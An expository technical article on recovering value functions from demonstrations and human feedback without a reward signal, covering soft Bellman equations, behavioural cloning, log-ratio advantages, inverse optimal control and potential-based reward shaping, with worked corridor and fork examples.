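# Learning value functions from demonstrations and human feedback without a reward signal

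## Rewards, returns and value functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents that act over many steps, such as a program playing a game, a robot arm, or a language model writing a reply word by word. A value function estimates how well things will go for such an agent from a given point onward. A chess player makes such an estimate when she judges a position to be winning long before mate. Programs usually learn their value functions from rewards, which are numbers the agent receives as it acts. Researchers have also found ways to learn them without rewards, from recordings of experts or from people's opinions of what an agent did. The ordinary definitions, which all start from rewards, make it easier to see what these methods recover.

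### Values on a short corridor

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s'. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

As an example, an agent is in a corridor with a start square, a middle square and a goal. In the start and middle squares, it can go or wait. Going takes it from the start to the middle, or from the middle to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other action gives a reward of 0.

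The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes twice from the start has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it waits once first, the return drops to 0.81.

The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. For the policy that always goes, V(middle) = 1 and V(start) = 0.9. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards, so Q(start, wait) = 0.81. The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus V(s), the gain or loss from taking action a instead of following the policy at that step. At the start, the advantage is −0.09 for waiting and 0 for going.

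All of these numbers depend on the agent's policy. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin between going and waiting, in the same corridor with the same rewards, V(middle) falls to 0.909 and V(start) to 0.744. Going from the start now has an advantage of +0.074, because it is better than choosing by coin toss. It therefore matters a good deal whether a value function learned from demonstrations gives values for the expert's policy, the learner's policy or the best possible policy.

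Values in neighbouring states constrain each other through the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] ]

For the coin-tossing agent in the middle square, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.909, as it should. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the equation into a procedure. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate of V(s) part of the way toward r + γV(s'), the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It needs no model of the environment and doesn't have to wait for the episode to end. If the estimates start at zero, each update moves them halfway, and the agent always goes, the first run lifts the middle square to 0.5 and leaves the start at 0. The second lifts the start to 0.225 and the middle to 0.75. Value spreads backwards from the goal, and the only outside information is the reward of 1 at the goal. If that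 reward were 0, the estimates would stay at zero.

### Charging for departures from a reference policy

Many methods that learn without rewards build on a variant of this setting in which the designer fixes a reference policy π_ref and penalizes the agent at every step by β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its policy and the reference. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, subtract this penalty from the reward inside the return. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses a uniform reference policy, as Liu (2026) notes in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, while people fine-tuning a language model use the pretrained model.

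The best achievable values then satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

Without the penalty, the optimal V(s) would be the largest Q(s,a). The logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum, which is why the values are called "soft". In the corridor, with the coin toss as reference and β = 0.1, the soft values are about 0.952 for the middle square and 0.813 for the start. The best policy goes with probability 0.81 from the middle and 0.78 from the start, because always going would add more to the penalty than to the return. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the soft values approach the ordinary optimal ones as β shrinks. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) adds that this limit covers only actions to which the reference gives some probability. Whatever the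 value of β, the best policy never takes an action that the reference never takes.

Schulman and colleagues leave the current step's KL penalty out of Q because it doesn't depend on which action the agent samples. V is therefore the expected Q minus that penalty. In the middle square, the expected Q is 0.972 and the penalty is 0.020, so V is again 0.952. Soft advantages average to the penalty under their own policy, rather than to zero as ordinary advantages do. The soft-optimal policy is the reference policy multiplied by exp(A/β), so the soft advantage A equals β log(π/π_ref).

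*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* defines the soft value of a language model's partial reply as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over completions sampled from the reference model. This works because appending a word has only one possible result. When the environment itself is random, the analogous formula also averages over that randomness inside the exponential, which makes the values risk-seeking. Liu points out that learning these values can take a number of samples exponential in H/β, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. The soft Bellman equation above avoids the problem by using a plain average over next states.

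### What it means to have no reward signal

Learning without an explicit reward signal means that the environment returns no score and the learner has expert trajectories, human judgements, or both. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard imitation problem as a Markov decision process without the reward function. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) still evaluates the imitator by a reward, but the imitator never observes it.

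The main reason to learn value functions without a reward signal is that rewards are hard to write. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that experts often know how to perform a task without knowing how to program it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup, which is easy to show but hard to put in a formula. Mistakes are easy to make even in the corridor example. If γ = 1, an agent that reaches the goal gets a return of 1 however long it takes, so the reward no longer favours an agent that hurries.

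An agent can also maximize its reward without achieving the goal its designer intended. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them even when that loses the game. Some people can judge how well a task is done even if they can't do it themselves. Zhang and colleagues compare them to a sports coach, who improves athletes without being able to match them.

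A value is a sum of rewards, but demonstrations don't show the rewards. Suppose a recording shows an expert taking two steps down the corridor to the goal. This behaviour is optimal if the reward at the goal is 1, which gives the start a value of 0.9. It is also optimal if the reward at the goal is 10, which gives the start a value of 9, or if the goal gives no reward and every step has a reward of −1, which gives the start a value of −1.9. If all rewards are zero, the two steps are as good as any other behaviour. The recording alone therefore can't determine the scale of the values or their zero point. Potential-based shaping adds a term to the reward without changing the optimal policy, so even more reward functions fit the recording. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, faces the same ambiguity. Any method that produces definite values from demonstrations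 must rely on some further assumption.

### Behavioural cloning and its compounding errors

One response is to copy the expert's actions without learning a value function. Behavioural cloning collects the expert's state–action pairs and trains a policy to make those actions likely, by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the data. For language models, this is called supervised fine-tuning. The idea is old and can work with a small network. Osa and colleagues describe ALVINN, a driving system from 1988 that steered a vehicle across North America using a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units.

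Cloned policies are known to drift. The training data cover states that the expert reached, but the policy has to act in states that it reaches itself. One mistake takes the policy to an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give a worst-case bound of T²ε mistakes over T steps for a policy with error rate ε on the expert's own states. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the policy would make about one mistake if it stayed in the expert's states, but the bound allows 100, or one at every step.

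Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels each state it reached with the correct action, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the expert's future costs, which is an advantage with its sign flipped. In the corridor, one wait adds at most 0.1 to an expert's future costs, so mistakes do little harm. On a cliff road, u would be very large and DAgger would gain little. The harm done by cloning errors therefore depends on the value function, which cloning never estimates.

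Researchers still disagree about how bad the drift is in practice. Foster and colleagues trace the quadratic growth partly to the choice of loss. They prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss has only linear growth when the reward at each step is at most 1, and no growth when the total reward has a fixed range. The result requires a deterministic expert, one policy shared across all time steps, and a learner flexible enough to represent the expert exactly. The last condition seems to matter a lot. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found strong dependence on the horizon in its experiments, and suggests that the cause may be a mismatch between learner and expert more than a shortage of data.

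Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous, even in apparently benign control systems, whereas errors with discrete tokens grow at most polynomially. Exponential growth is the worst case. Their analysis exempts expert data that are sufficiently spread out, and Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with the horizon when they used behavior cloning on a simulated walking robot.

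Imitation policies in robotics can fail often, and it is hard to attribute the failures to drift alone. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on Libero-10, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current image succeeded 19.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for policies that committed to several actions at once. But a policy that chose single actions from an image several steps old reached 86.8%. Older images contain less accumulated error, and they also help with human habits such as pausing. Demonstrators opening a drawer tend to pause at the handle, and a policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long the pause has lasted. A method that infers values from demonstrations has a related problem, because it may take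 the pause as evidence that waiting is good.

Behavioural cloning also penalises a harmless deviation as heavily as a fatal one if the expert was equally unlikely to make either. Distinguishing between them requires a value function.

### The kinds of data, and where rewards creep back in

People can supply more than recordings, and the corridor is enough to show what each kind of data looks like:

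- Action labels: an expert marks "go" as the right action in the start square, either by doing it or by answering a query, as in DAgger.
- Ratings: someone watches the agent wait and marks it down. Whether the mark refers to that one step or to everything likely to follow is a separate problem.
- Interventions: someone lets the agent run and takes the controls when it has dawdled too long. The moment of taking over carries information, and so does the long stretch in which nobody did.
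- Comparisons: someone sees two runs, one with a wait and one without, and picks the better.
- Elapsed time: nobody judges anything. The recording itself shows that the start is two steps from the end and the middle one.

Several methods that use such data add rewards back in. SQIL, an imitation method from 2019, assigns a constant reward of 1 to every demonstrated step and 0 to the agent's own steps, then runs soft Q-learning, which fits Q to the soft Bellman equation. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, class this as labelling with sparse proxy rewards. Selecting demonstrations can also add a reward implicitly. The Libero demonstrations that Lazzati and colleagues used were all successful, so a person or program had already applied a one-bit reward by marking each attempt as a pass or a fail.

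Learning from elapsed time is also a borderline case. If we assume that reaching the end of the recording gives a reward of 1 and that the expert wasted no steps, then a state n steps from the end has value γ^(n−1). This gives 1 for the middle square and 0.9 for the start, the same values as with the reward. The boundary between learning with and without a reward is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much someone had to know about the task to choose the constant, the label or the end point.

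## How likelihood under a reference policy reveals an advantage

One way to get definite numbers is to assume that the expert is soft-optimal against a reference policy that the learner also knows. The expert then departs from the reference only where the gain in value justifies the penalty for departing, so the log-ratio between the two policies measures the advantage of each departure.

### Deriving the identity

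Take one state s and hold the values of all later states fixed, so that Q(s,a) is a plain number for each action. The expert still has to choose the probabilities π(a|s). The best ones maximize

Σ_a π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) ]

Define Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), and let π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s). Dividing by Z(s) makes these probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives Q(s,a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s). Substituting this for Q turns the expression above into

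β log Z(s) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*. The best achievable value is V(s) = β log Z(s), which is the soft Bellman equation again. Writing exp(V(s)/β) for Z(s) gives

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

and taking logarithms gives the identity:

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

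In the corridor, with the coin toss as reference and β = 0.1, the best policy goes from the middle square with probability 0.807, and 0.1 × ln(0.807/0.5) = 0.048. This matches the advantage of going, which is its Q-value of 1 minus the state's value of 0.952.

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses similar algebra for language-model agents, but the optimization step is much older. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, note that earlier work used that step to characterize Bayesian inference. The reference policy corresponds to the prior, exp(Q/β) to the likelihood and the optimal policy to the posterior. Computing an advantage from two policies is like inferring the strength of evidence from a person's beliefs before and after seeing it.

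The identity also holds when transitions are random, because Q already averages over the possible next states. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this on the condition that the reference policy gives every action some probability. The paper applies the identity to pairs of published language models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, to get an advantage for every word the later model writes, with no further training.

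### One expert, two references

Suppose β = 1 and an expert at a fork goes left 80% of the time. The advantages depend on the reference:

| Reference (left/right) | Advantage of left | Advantage of right |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 | ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 |
| 90/10 | ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 | ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 |

The expert seems to prefer left relative to the even reference, but right relative to the 90/10 reference. Under the 90/10 reference, an agent with no preference would go left 90% of the time, and the expert does so less often. An expert's most common action can therefore have a negative advantage.

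Comparing a model's log-probabilities with those of a reference model is often useful. Oh and colleagues give the example of a simulated airline agent that correctly refused to cancel a booking. The commands it used to look up the booking had low raw log-probabilities, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary English. Their log-ratios were positive because the reference model assigned them even lower probabilities.

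*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) notes that the log-ratios, averaged over actions drawn from the reference, equal −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. For the even reference, the average is (0.47 − 0.92)/2, or about −0.22. If someone clones a policy from good demonstrations, uses it as the reference and then trains further, the demonstrated actions will on average score below zero even though they were good.

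### The missing anchor

An advantage compares the actions available in one state but doesn't measure how good the state itself is. With the even reference, the Q-values at the fork could be 0.47 and −0.92 with V = 0, or 100.47 and 99.08 with V = 100. The expert would go left 80% of the time in both cases. Rafailov and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a language model's logits, the raw scores it converts into word probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes the Q-values but not the probabilities.

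For judging single actions, this may not matter. Oh and colleagues see it as an advantage of the method, because a reward mixes the difficulty of the situation with the quality of the choice, and the log-ratio keeps only the second. But a value function needs the missing number in every state. The Bellman equation connects these numbers:

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − V(s)

The log-ratio is thus the reward plus a change in value, which makes it a shaped version of the reward. At steps where the reward is known, subtracting it from the log-ratio gives the change in value.

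### Adding log-ratios along a trajectory

The simplest case has deterministic transitions, γ = 1 and no reward before the end. Each log-ratio is then V(s_{i+1}) − V(s_i), the value after the action minus the value before it. In a sum over the first t actions, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

Σ_{i=0}^{t−1} β log(π*(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i)) = V(s_t) − V(s_0)

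Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It leaves one unknown for the whole trajectory, V(s_0), instead of one for every state.

A language model whose finished answer gets a grade fits these conditions. Suppose an answer has two words, the reference picks each from two equally likely options, and only one of the four possible answers earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. With β = 1, the soft value of the empty answer is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), or ln((3 + e)/4) = 0.357. After a correct first word it is ln((1 + e)/2) = 0.620, and after a wrong one it is 0. The soft-optimal policy picks the correct first word with probability 0.650 and then the correct second word with probability 0.731. The log-ratios of these probabilities to the reference's 0.5 are 0.263 and 0.380, which add up to 0.643, the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.357. After a wrong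 first word, the log-ratio is 0 for either second word because neither can earn the reward.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) removes the last unknown by defining the reward as the log-ratio of the whole answer. It then proves by induction that the partial sums are the soft values of the partial answers. The starting value is β times the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref under the reference, and that average is 1, so V(s_0) = 0. As a result, the sums are no longer comparable across prompts. An easy question and a hard one both start at zero, even if the model is far more likely to answer the easy one correctly. Direct preference optimization avoids this problem because it compares two answers to the same prompt, so the starting value cancels.

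The identity still holds when transitions are random, but the sum of log-ratios no longer telescopes. If a tool-using agent sends a sensible search query and the search engine happens to return nothing, the log-ratio reflects the query's expected result rather than the empty one. The sum therefore excludes the effect of luck in the environment. It measures how well the agent chose, which can differ a lot from how well the run is going.

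The scores can still be useful in such environments. Oh and colleagues had agents attempt each task eight times on four tool-use benchmarks, then used the log-ratios to pick one attempt. Average success rose from 33.1% for a random pick to 38.8% with Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. Always picking the best attempt would have reached 45.4% and 67.5%, respectively. They chose separately for each application whether to combine the log-ratios using averages, minima or maxima, although the telescoping argument supports only a plain sum. A single fixed rule also beat the alternatives they tested, so the choice of rule doesn't explain the whole gain.

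### Dvijotham and Todorov's method

If an action is a choice of next state, the advantages at one state compare the values of its neighbours, and one anchor can serve for all of them. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) uses this to recover an entire value function from an expert's moves. The reference policy is the passive dynamics p(x'|x), the probability that a system in state x moves to x' when nobody controls it. For example, the passive dynamics of a pendulum describe how it swings under gravity and random jolts. The controller can replace p with another distribution π(x'|x), and the cost of each step is the KL divergence between the two plus a state cost q(x) ≥ 0. The KL term has weight 1, so the temperature is 1. The paper's value function v(x) is the expected cost still to come, which equals −V(x).

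They define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)). The optimal controller multiplies the passive probability of each next state by its desirability and rescales:

π*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / Σ_y p(y|x) z(y)

For a task that ends when the system reaches a terminal state, the Bellman equation becomes z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ_y p(y|x) z(y). Such problems are called linearly solvable because this equation is linear in z.

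To infer values, the learner needs the passive dynamics and a set of expert moves from x to x'. The moves don't have to form complete trajectories. The formula for π* gives the probability of each move, and so the negative log-likelihood of the data, up to a term that doesn't depend on v:

L(v) = Σ_x a(x) v(x) + Σ_x b(x) log Σ_y p(y|x) exp(−v(y))

Here a(x) counts the moves that arrive at x and b(x) counts those that leave it. L is convex in v, so a numerical search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The same function written in terms of z isn't convex, and Dvijotham and Todorov found that searching over z was slower and got stuck in such minima. Once the learner has v, the state cost follows from q(x) = v(x) + log Σ_y p(y|x) exp(−v(y)). This method never solves the control problem, whereas earlier methods guessed a cost, solved the whole control problem for it,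 compared the result with the expert and tried again.

The corridor shows why the values are determined up to a single constant. Suppose that in both squares the passive dynamics move the agent forward half the time and otherwise leave it in place, and that the expert moves forward 80% of the time. The expert's odds of moving forward from the start are 4 to 1, so v(start) − v(middle) = ln 4 = 1.39. The odds are the same in the middle, so v(middle) − v(goal) = 1.39. Setting v(goal) = 0 fixes the constant and gives values of 1.39 for the middle and 2.77 for the start. The cost formula then gives 0.92 for each of the two squares.

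Adding a constant to every v leaves L unchanged, because the first sum rises by exactly as much as the second falls. Adding it to the middle square's v alone would change the odds of moving there from the start. In an ordinary decision process, unknown rewards for individual actions could offset that change. Here the only unknown cost depends on the current state and is the same for all moves out of it, so it can't. Dvijotham and Todorov describe the values as unique given the policy, which is true once the constant is fixed. If the states fell into separate groups, and the possible moves from each state all led into the same group, a constant would have to be fixed for each group.

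Dvijotham and Todorov compared their method with three earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, by Ng and Russell, by Abbeel and Ng, and by Syed and colleagues. In the first test, a grid world with obstacles, all four algorithms received the exact frequencies with which an optimal agent visits each square, as if the recordings were unlimited. The grid world was an ordinary decision process, so the researchers had to convert it approximately into a linearly solvable one. The cost of their policy was 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it at size 40. The algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and colleagues recovered the optimal policy exactly, but they produce no value function. The new method's value function was very similar to the true one, while the one derived from Ng and Russell's algorithm looked quite different. The new method was also the fastest at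 every grid size. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Dvijotham and Todorov show to be the special case of uniform passive dynamics, gave the same answer but took about 20 times as long.

On balancing a pendulum, their policy had an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 57.21 for Syed's. The test favored their method, because the pendulum problem was linearly solvable to begin with and the other algorithms had to choose from a coarse set of actions, only 10 in Abbeel and Ng's case. On a related task with limited data (12,000 recorded moves), a table with a separate value for each state did quite poorly, while a smoother function built from ten adjustable bumps recovered the values quite accurately.

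The method's assumptions rule out many problems. The main restriction, as Dvijotham and Todorov note in their 2012 chapter, is that a controller can only bring about what could also happen by chance. The learner must also know the passive dynamics. Osa and colleagues object that a value function may be harder to approximate than a reward in continuous spaces, and that it may be useless if the dynamics change. Dvijotham and Todorov had anticipated the first objection, noting that algorithms that learn a cost must still solve the control problem, so they also need a good way to represent values or policies. As for the second, their method does recover a cost that could carry over to new dynamics, but using it would require solving the control problem after all.

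### When the reference, temperature or support is wrong

A wrong reference does no harm as long as the advantages computed from it are used only with that same reference. In the fork example, multiplying either the 90/10 reference or the even one by the exponentials of its own advantages gives back 80/20. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) shows this for distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. If the student's reward is the log-ratio of teacher to reference, and the student is penalized with equal weight for departing from that reference, the reference cancels out.

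The reference stops cancelling when the weights differ. Doubling the advantages at the fork moves the policy to 94% left with the even reference, but to 64% left with the 90/10 one. Yang and colleagues scale up the log-ratio to push a student beyond its teachers. When they merged several specialist models back into their shared base model, the student outperformed every specialist. When the teacher was larger than the student, the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning was a better reference than the student's starting model, but using it requires access to a second large model and more computation.

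Oh and colleagues measured the cost of a wrong reference directly. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on two puzzle games, so they knew the true reference. For each of 64 new puzzles per game, they generated 128 attempts and picked one by its log-ratios. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game with deterministic moves, the true reference led to a successful attempt every time. Replacing it with the base model from which the instruction-tuned one came left a gain of only 4.1 percentage points over a random pick. The reason is visible in the algebra:

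log(π*/π_base) = log(π*/π_ref) + log(π_ref/π_base)

The last term reflects what instruction tuning changed, which has little to do with pushing boxes. Averaging the weights of the base model and the final model gave a reference that recovered about 60% of the lost performance. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, all three references gave similar gains and fell well short of perfect selection. This fits the point about luck, since log-ratios can't account for the slips an attempt happened to avoid.

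They advise choosing a reference that is neither too close to the trained policy nor too far from it. This makes sense as a way to cope with not knowing the correct reference, but it doesn't follow from the identity, under which only one reference is correct for a given reward and temperature.

The trained policy may also fall short of the optimum. Oh and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly check whether a published model is close to it. They argue that their result also applies to algorithms without an explicit KL penalty, because clipping the size of each update keeps the policy near the reference. But staying near a reference is a weaker property than being soft-optimal relative to it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is soft-optimal for some reward, so the log-ratios of a half-trained model are exact advantages, but possibly for a reward nobody intended.

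The temperature β sets the scale of the advantages. If β were 0.1 at the fork instead of 1, the same behaviour would give advantages of 0.047 and −0.092. A wrong β doesn't change the ranking of actions within a state, but it invalidates comparisons with any outside quantity, such as a cost in dollars or another model's values. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, where they used a small model's log-ratios to train larger ones. They couldn't determine β from the two versions of the small model, so they adjusted the larger model's KL penalty during training instead of fixing it in advance. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 56.7% to 63.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, although the small model scored only 51.3%. Imitating the small model directly had lowered the larger model's score to about 50%.

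A high temperature β also makes soft values differ more from ordinary ones. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* proves that the optimal soft value is below the ordinary optimum by at most βH log(1/p_min), where H is the number of remaining steps and p_min is the smallest probability the reference policy gives any action. With β = 0.1, 100 steps and a p_min of 1%, the bound is 46, which guarantees nothing if the total reward is at most 1.

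Human experts pose another difficulty because the identity treats all their randomness as a deliberate trade-off between reward and penalty. If the expert at the fork always intends to go left but goes right by mistake one time in five, the estimated advantage of going right is still −0.92, whether going right is a nuisance or fatal. If the expert never makes this mistake, the estimate is minus infinity, even if going right is only slightly worse.

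Small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. Raising a word's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 gives a log-ratio of 2.3, about five times the log-ratio for the expert's preference for left, even though the model will still almost never write the word. Feng and colleagues use log-ratios only for the words to which the student gives the highest probabilities.

The log-ratio is undefined for any action to which the reference gives zero probability. Watson and colleagues' method, coherent soft imitation learning, assumes that the expert never takes such an action, and Dvijotham and Todorov build the same condition into their control problem. If a recording shows the expert taking one, the reference must be wrong. Such an action may be the best one available even if the expert never takes it, because a soft-optimal expert would avoid it whatever its reward.

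## Reward shaping and its link to the log-ratio

Because the log-ratio equals the reward plus a change in value, it is a form of reward shaping, an older technique for speeding up learning. When a reward arrives only at the end of a long task, the designer adds smaller rewards along the way. These added rewards can change which behavior earns the most reward. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, with a bonus for riding toward a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles of 20–50 metres radius around the starting point.

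### Why differences in potential are safe

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the bicycle problem to four squares in a row with a goal after the last. Each move forward or back gives a reward of −1, except the move onto the goal, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted, so the direct route from the first square totals 97. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between squares. The direct route now totals 106, but stepping back gives −1 and stepping forward again gives 2. Each such detour adds 1 to the total, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

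To fix this, Klassen assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four squares and 9 to the goal, then adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A forward move still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3. The direct route earns 106 as before, and a detour lowers the total by 2, the same as without any bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. The designer can choose any function Φ of the state as the potential and add

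F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step. The optimal policies with this addition are the same as without it. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards along a trajectory of T steps:

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

This sum telescopes like the earlier sum of log-ratios, because the powers of γ match. If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the term is zero as long as Φ is zero in every final state. Either way, the return from s_0 changes by −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent does, and a constant that all policies share can't change their ranking. The same sum, started from any state and first action, gives

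Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

for every policy, where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. Advantages therefore don't change at all. (Klassen's goal has a potential of 9 rather than 0, but without discounting only differences matter, so subtracting 9 from every potential fixes that.)

An agent can still earn a positive shaping reward by following a loop, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 in some state, leaving that state and returning in two steps earns 1.9. Repeating this forever earns 1.9/(1 − 0.81) = 10 in total, but every other policy that starts there also earns 10.

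A potential that comes from a trained network can violate the condition on final states. A network that estimates closeness to the goal, for example, gives its highest value at the goal, so the designer has to set the potential there to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for transitions, apart from one that rescales the reward, changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore cannot safely use such a bonus, although Bahrpeyma describes several other forms that are safe under extra assumptions.

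### The best potential, and what a potential does to learning

The theorem guarantees that a potential does no lasting harm. It doesn't guarantee that the potential helps. The ideal choice is the optimal value function V* itself, since V' = V − Φ then makes every optimal value zero. The expected shaped reward becomes

r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')] − V*(s) = A*(s,a)

which is the optimal advantage. In the corridor without a KL penalty, going now earns 0 in both squares, while waiting earns −0.09 at the start and −0.1 in the middle. The agent can simply take the best immediate reward, with no need to plan ahead.

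Anyone who knew V* would already have solved the task, so designers use estimates of it. Ng and colleagues tested a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. Klassen explains that Ng and colleagues estimated a square's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used this estimate, or half of it, as the potential.

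Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what a potential does during learning. Imagine two agents that use Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values and moves each entry toward r + γ max Q(s',a'). The first agent receives shaping rewards. The second doesn't, but its table starts higher by Φ(s) in each state. Suppose both tables have changed by the same amounts so far. For the next experience, the first agent's error is

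r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_{a'} Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)

and the second agent's error is

r + γ max_{a'} [Q(s',a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so the tables change by the same amount again, and by induction they always do. The agents also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values within a state, as most exploration rules do.

A potential is therefore an initial guess at the values, which experience gradually overwrites. For small problems, Wiewiora recommends putting the guess directly into the Q-table. But if the initial Q-values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal, whereas optimistic values keep the time polynomial in deterministic environments.

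The equivalence is less reliable for neural networks. Adding a constant to the potential should make no difference in theory, but Bahrpeyma reports a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that it affected how well deep reinforcement learning worked.

### Demonstrations as potentials

If a potential is a guess at the values, demonstrations are an obvious place to get one. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, assume that the agent has a true but sparse reward as well as some demonstrations. Their potential measures how close an action comes to something the demonstrator did:

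Φ(s,a) = max exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d))

The maximum is over demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator took the same action a. The potential is 1 at a demonstrated state and action and falls toward 0 with distance, at a rate set by the matrix Σ. It is a crude guess at a value function, because a demonstrated action has a potential of 1 whether it comes at the start of the task or just before success. Without discounting, the agent gets no shaping reward for following the demonstration, loses up to 1 by leaving it, and regains what it lost by rejoining it.

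Brys and colleagues tested the method on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a demonstration of 128 steps, it learned much faster than from the reward alone. It also reached near-optimal policies from demonstrations orders of magnitude shorter than pure imitation needed. With the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, imitation did better. The demonstrator made 5% of its moves at random, and the decision tree used for imitation smoothed these out, while the potential gave them the same weight as any other move.

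In a version of Super Mario, the demonstrators' average scores ranged from 962 points for a weak agent to about 2,619 for a near-optimal one, with a human at 1,924. The method matched or beat the alternatives in every case. However, the best Mario results came from using the demonstrations only to set the initial Q-values, without changing the rewards, so these results support using demonstrations as an initial guess more than using them to shape rewards.

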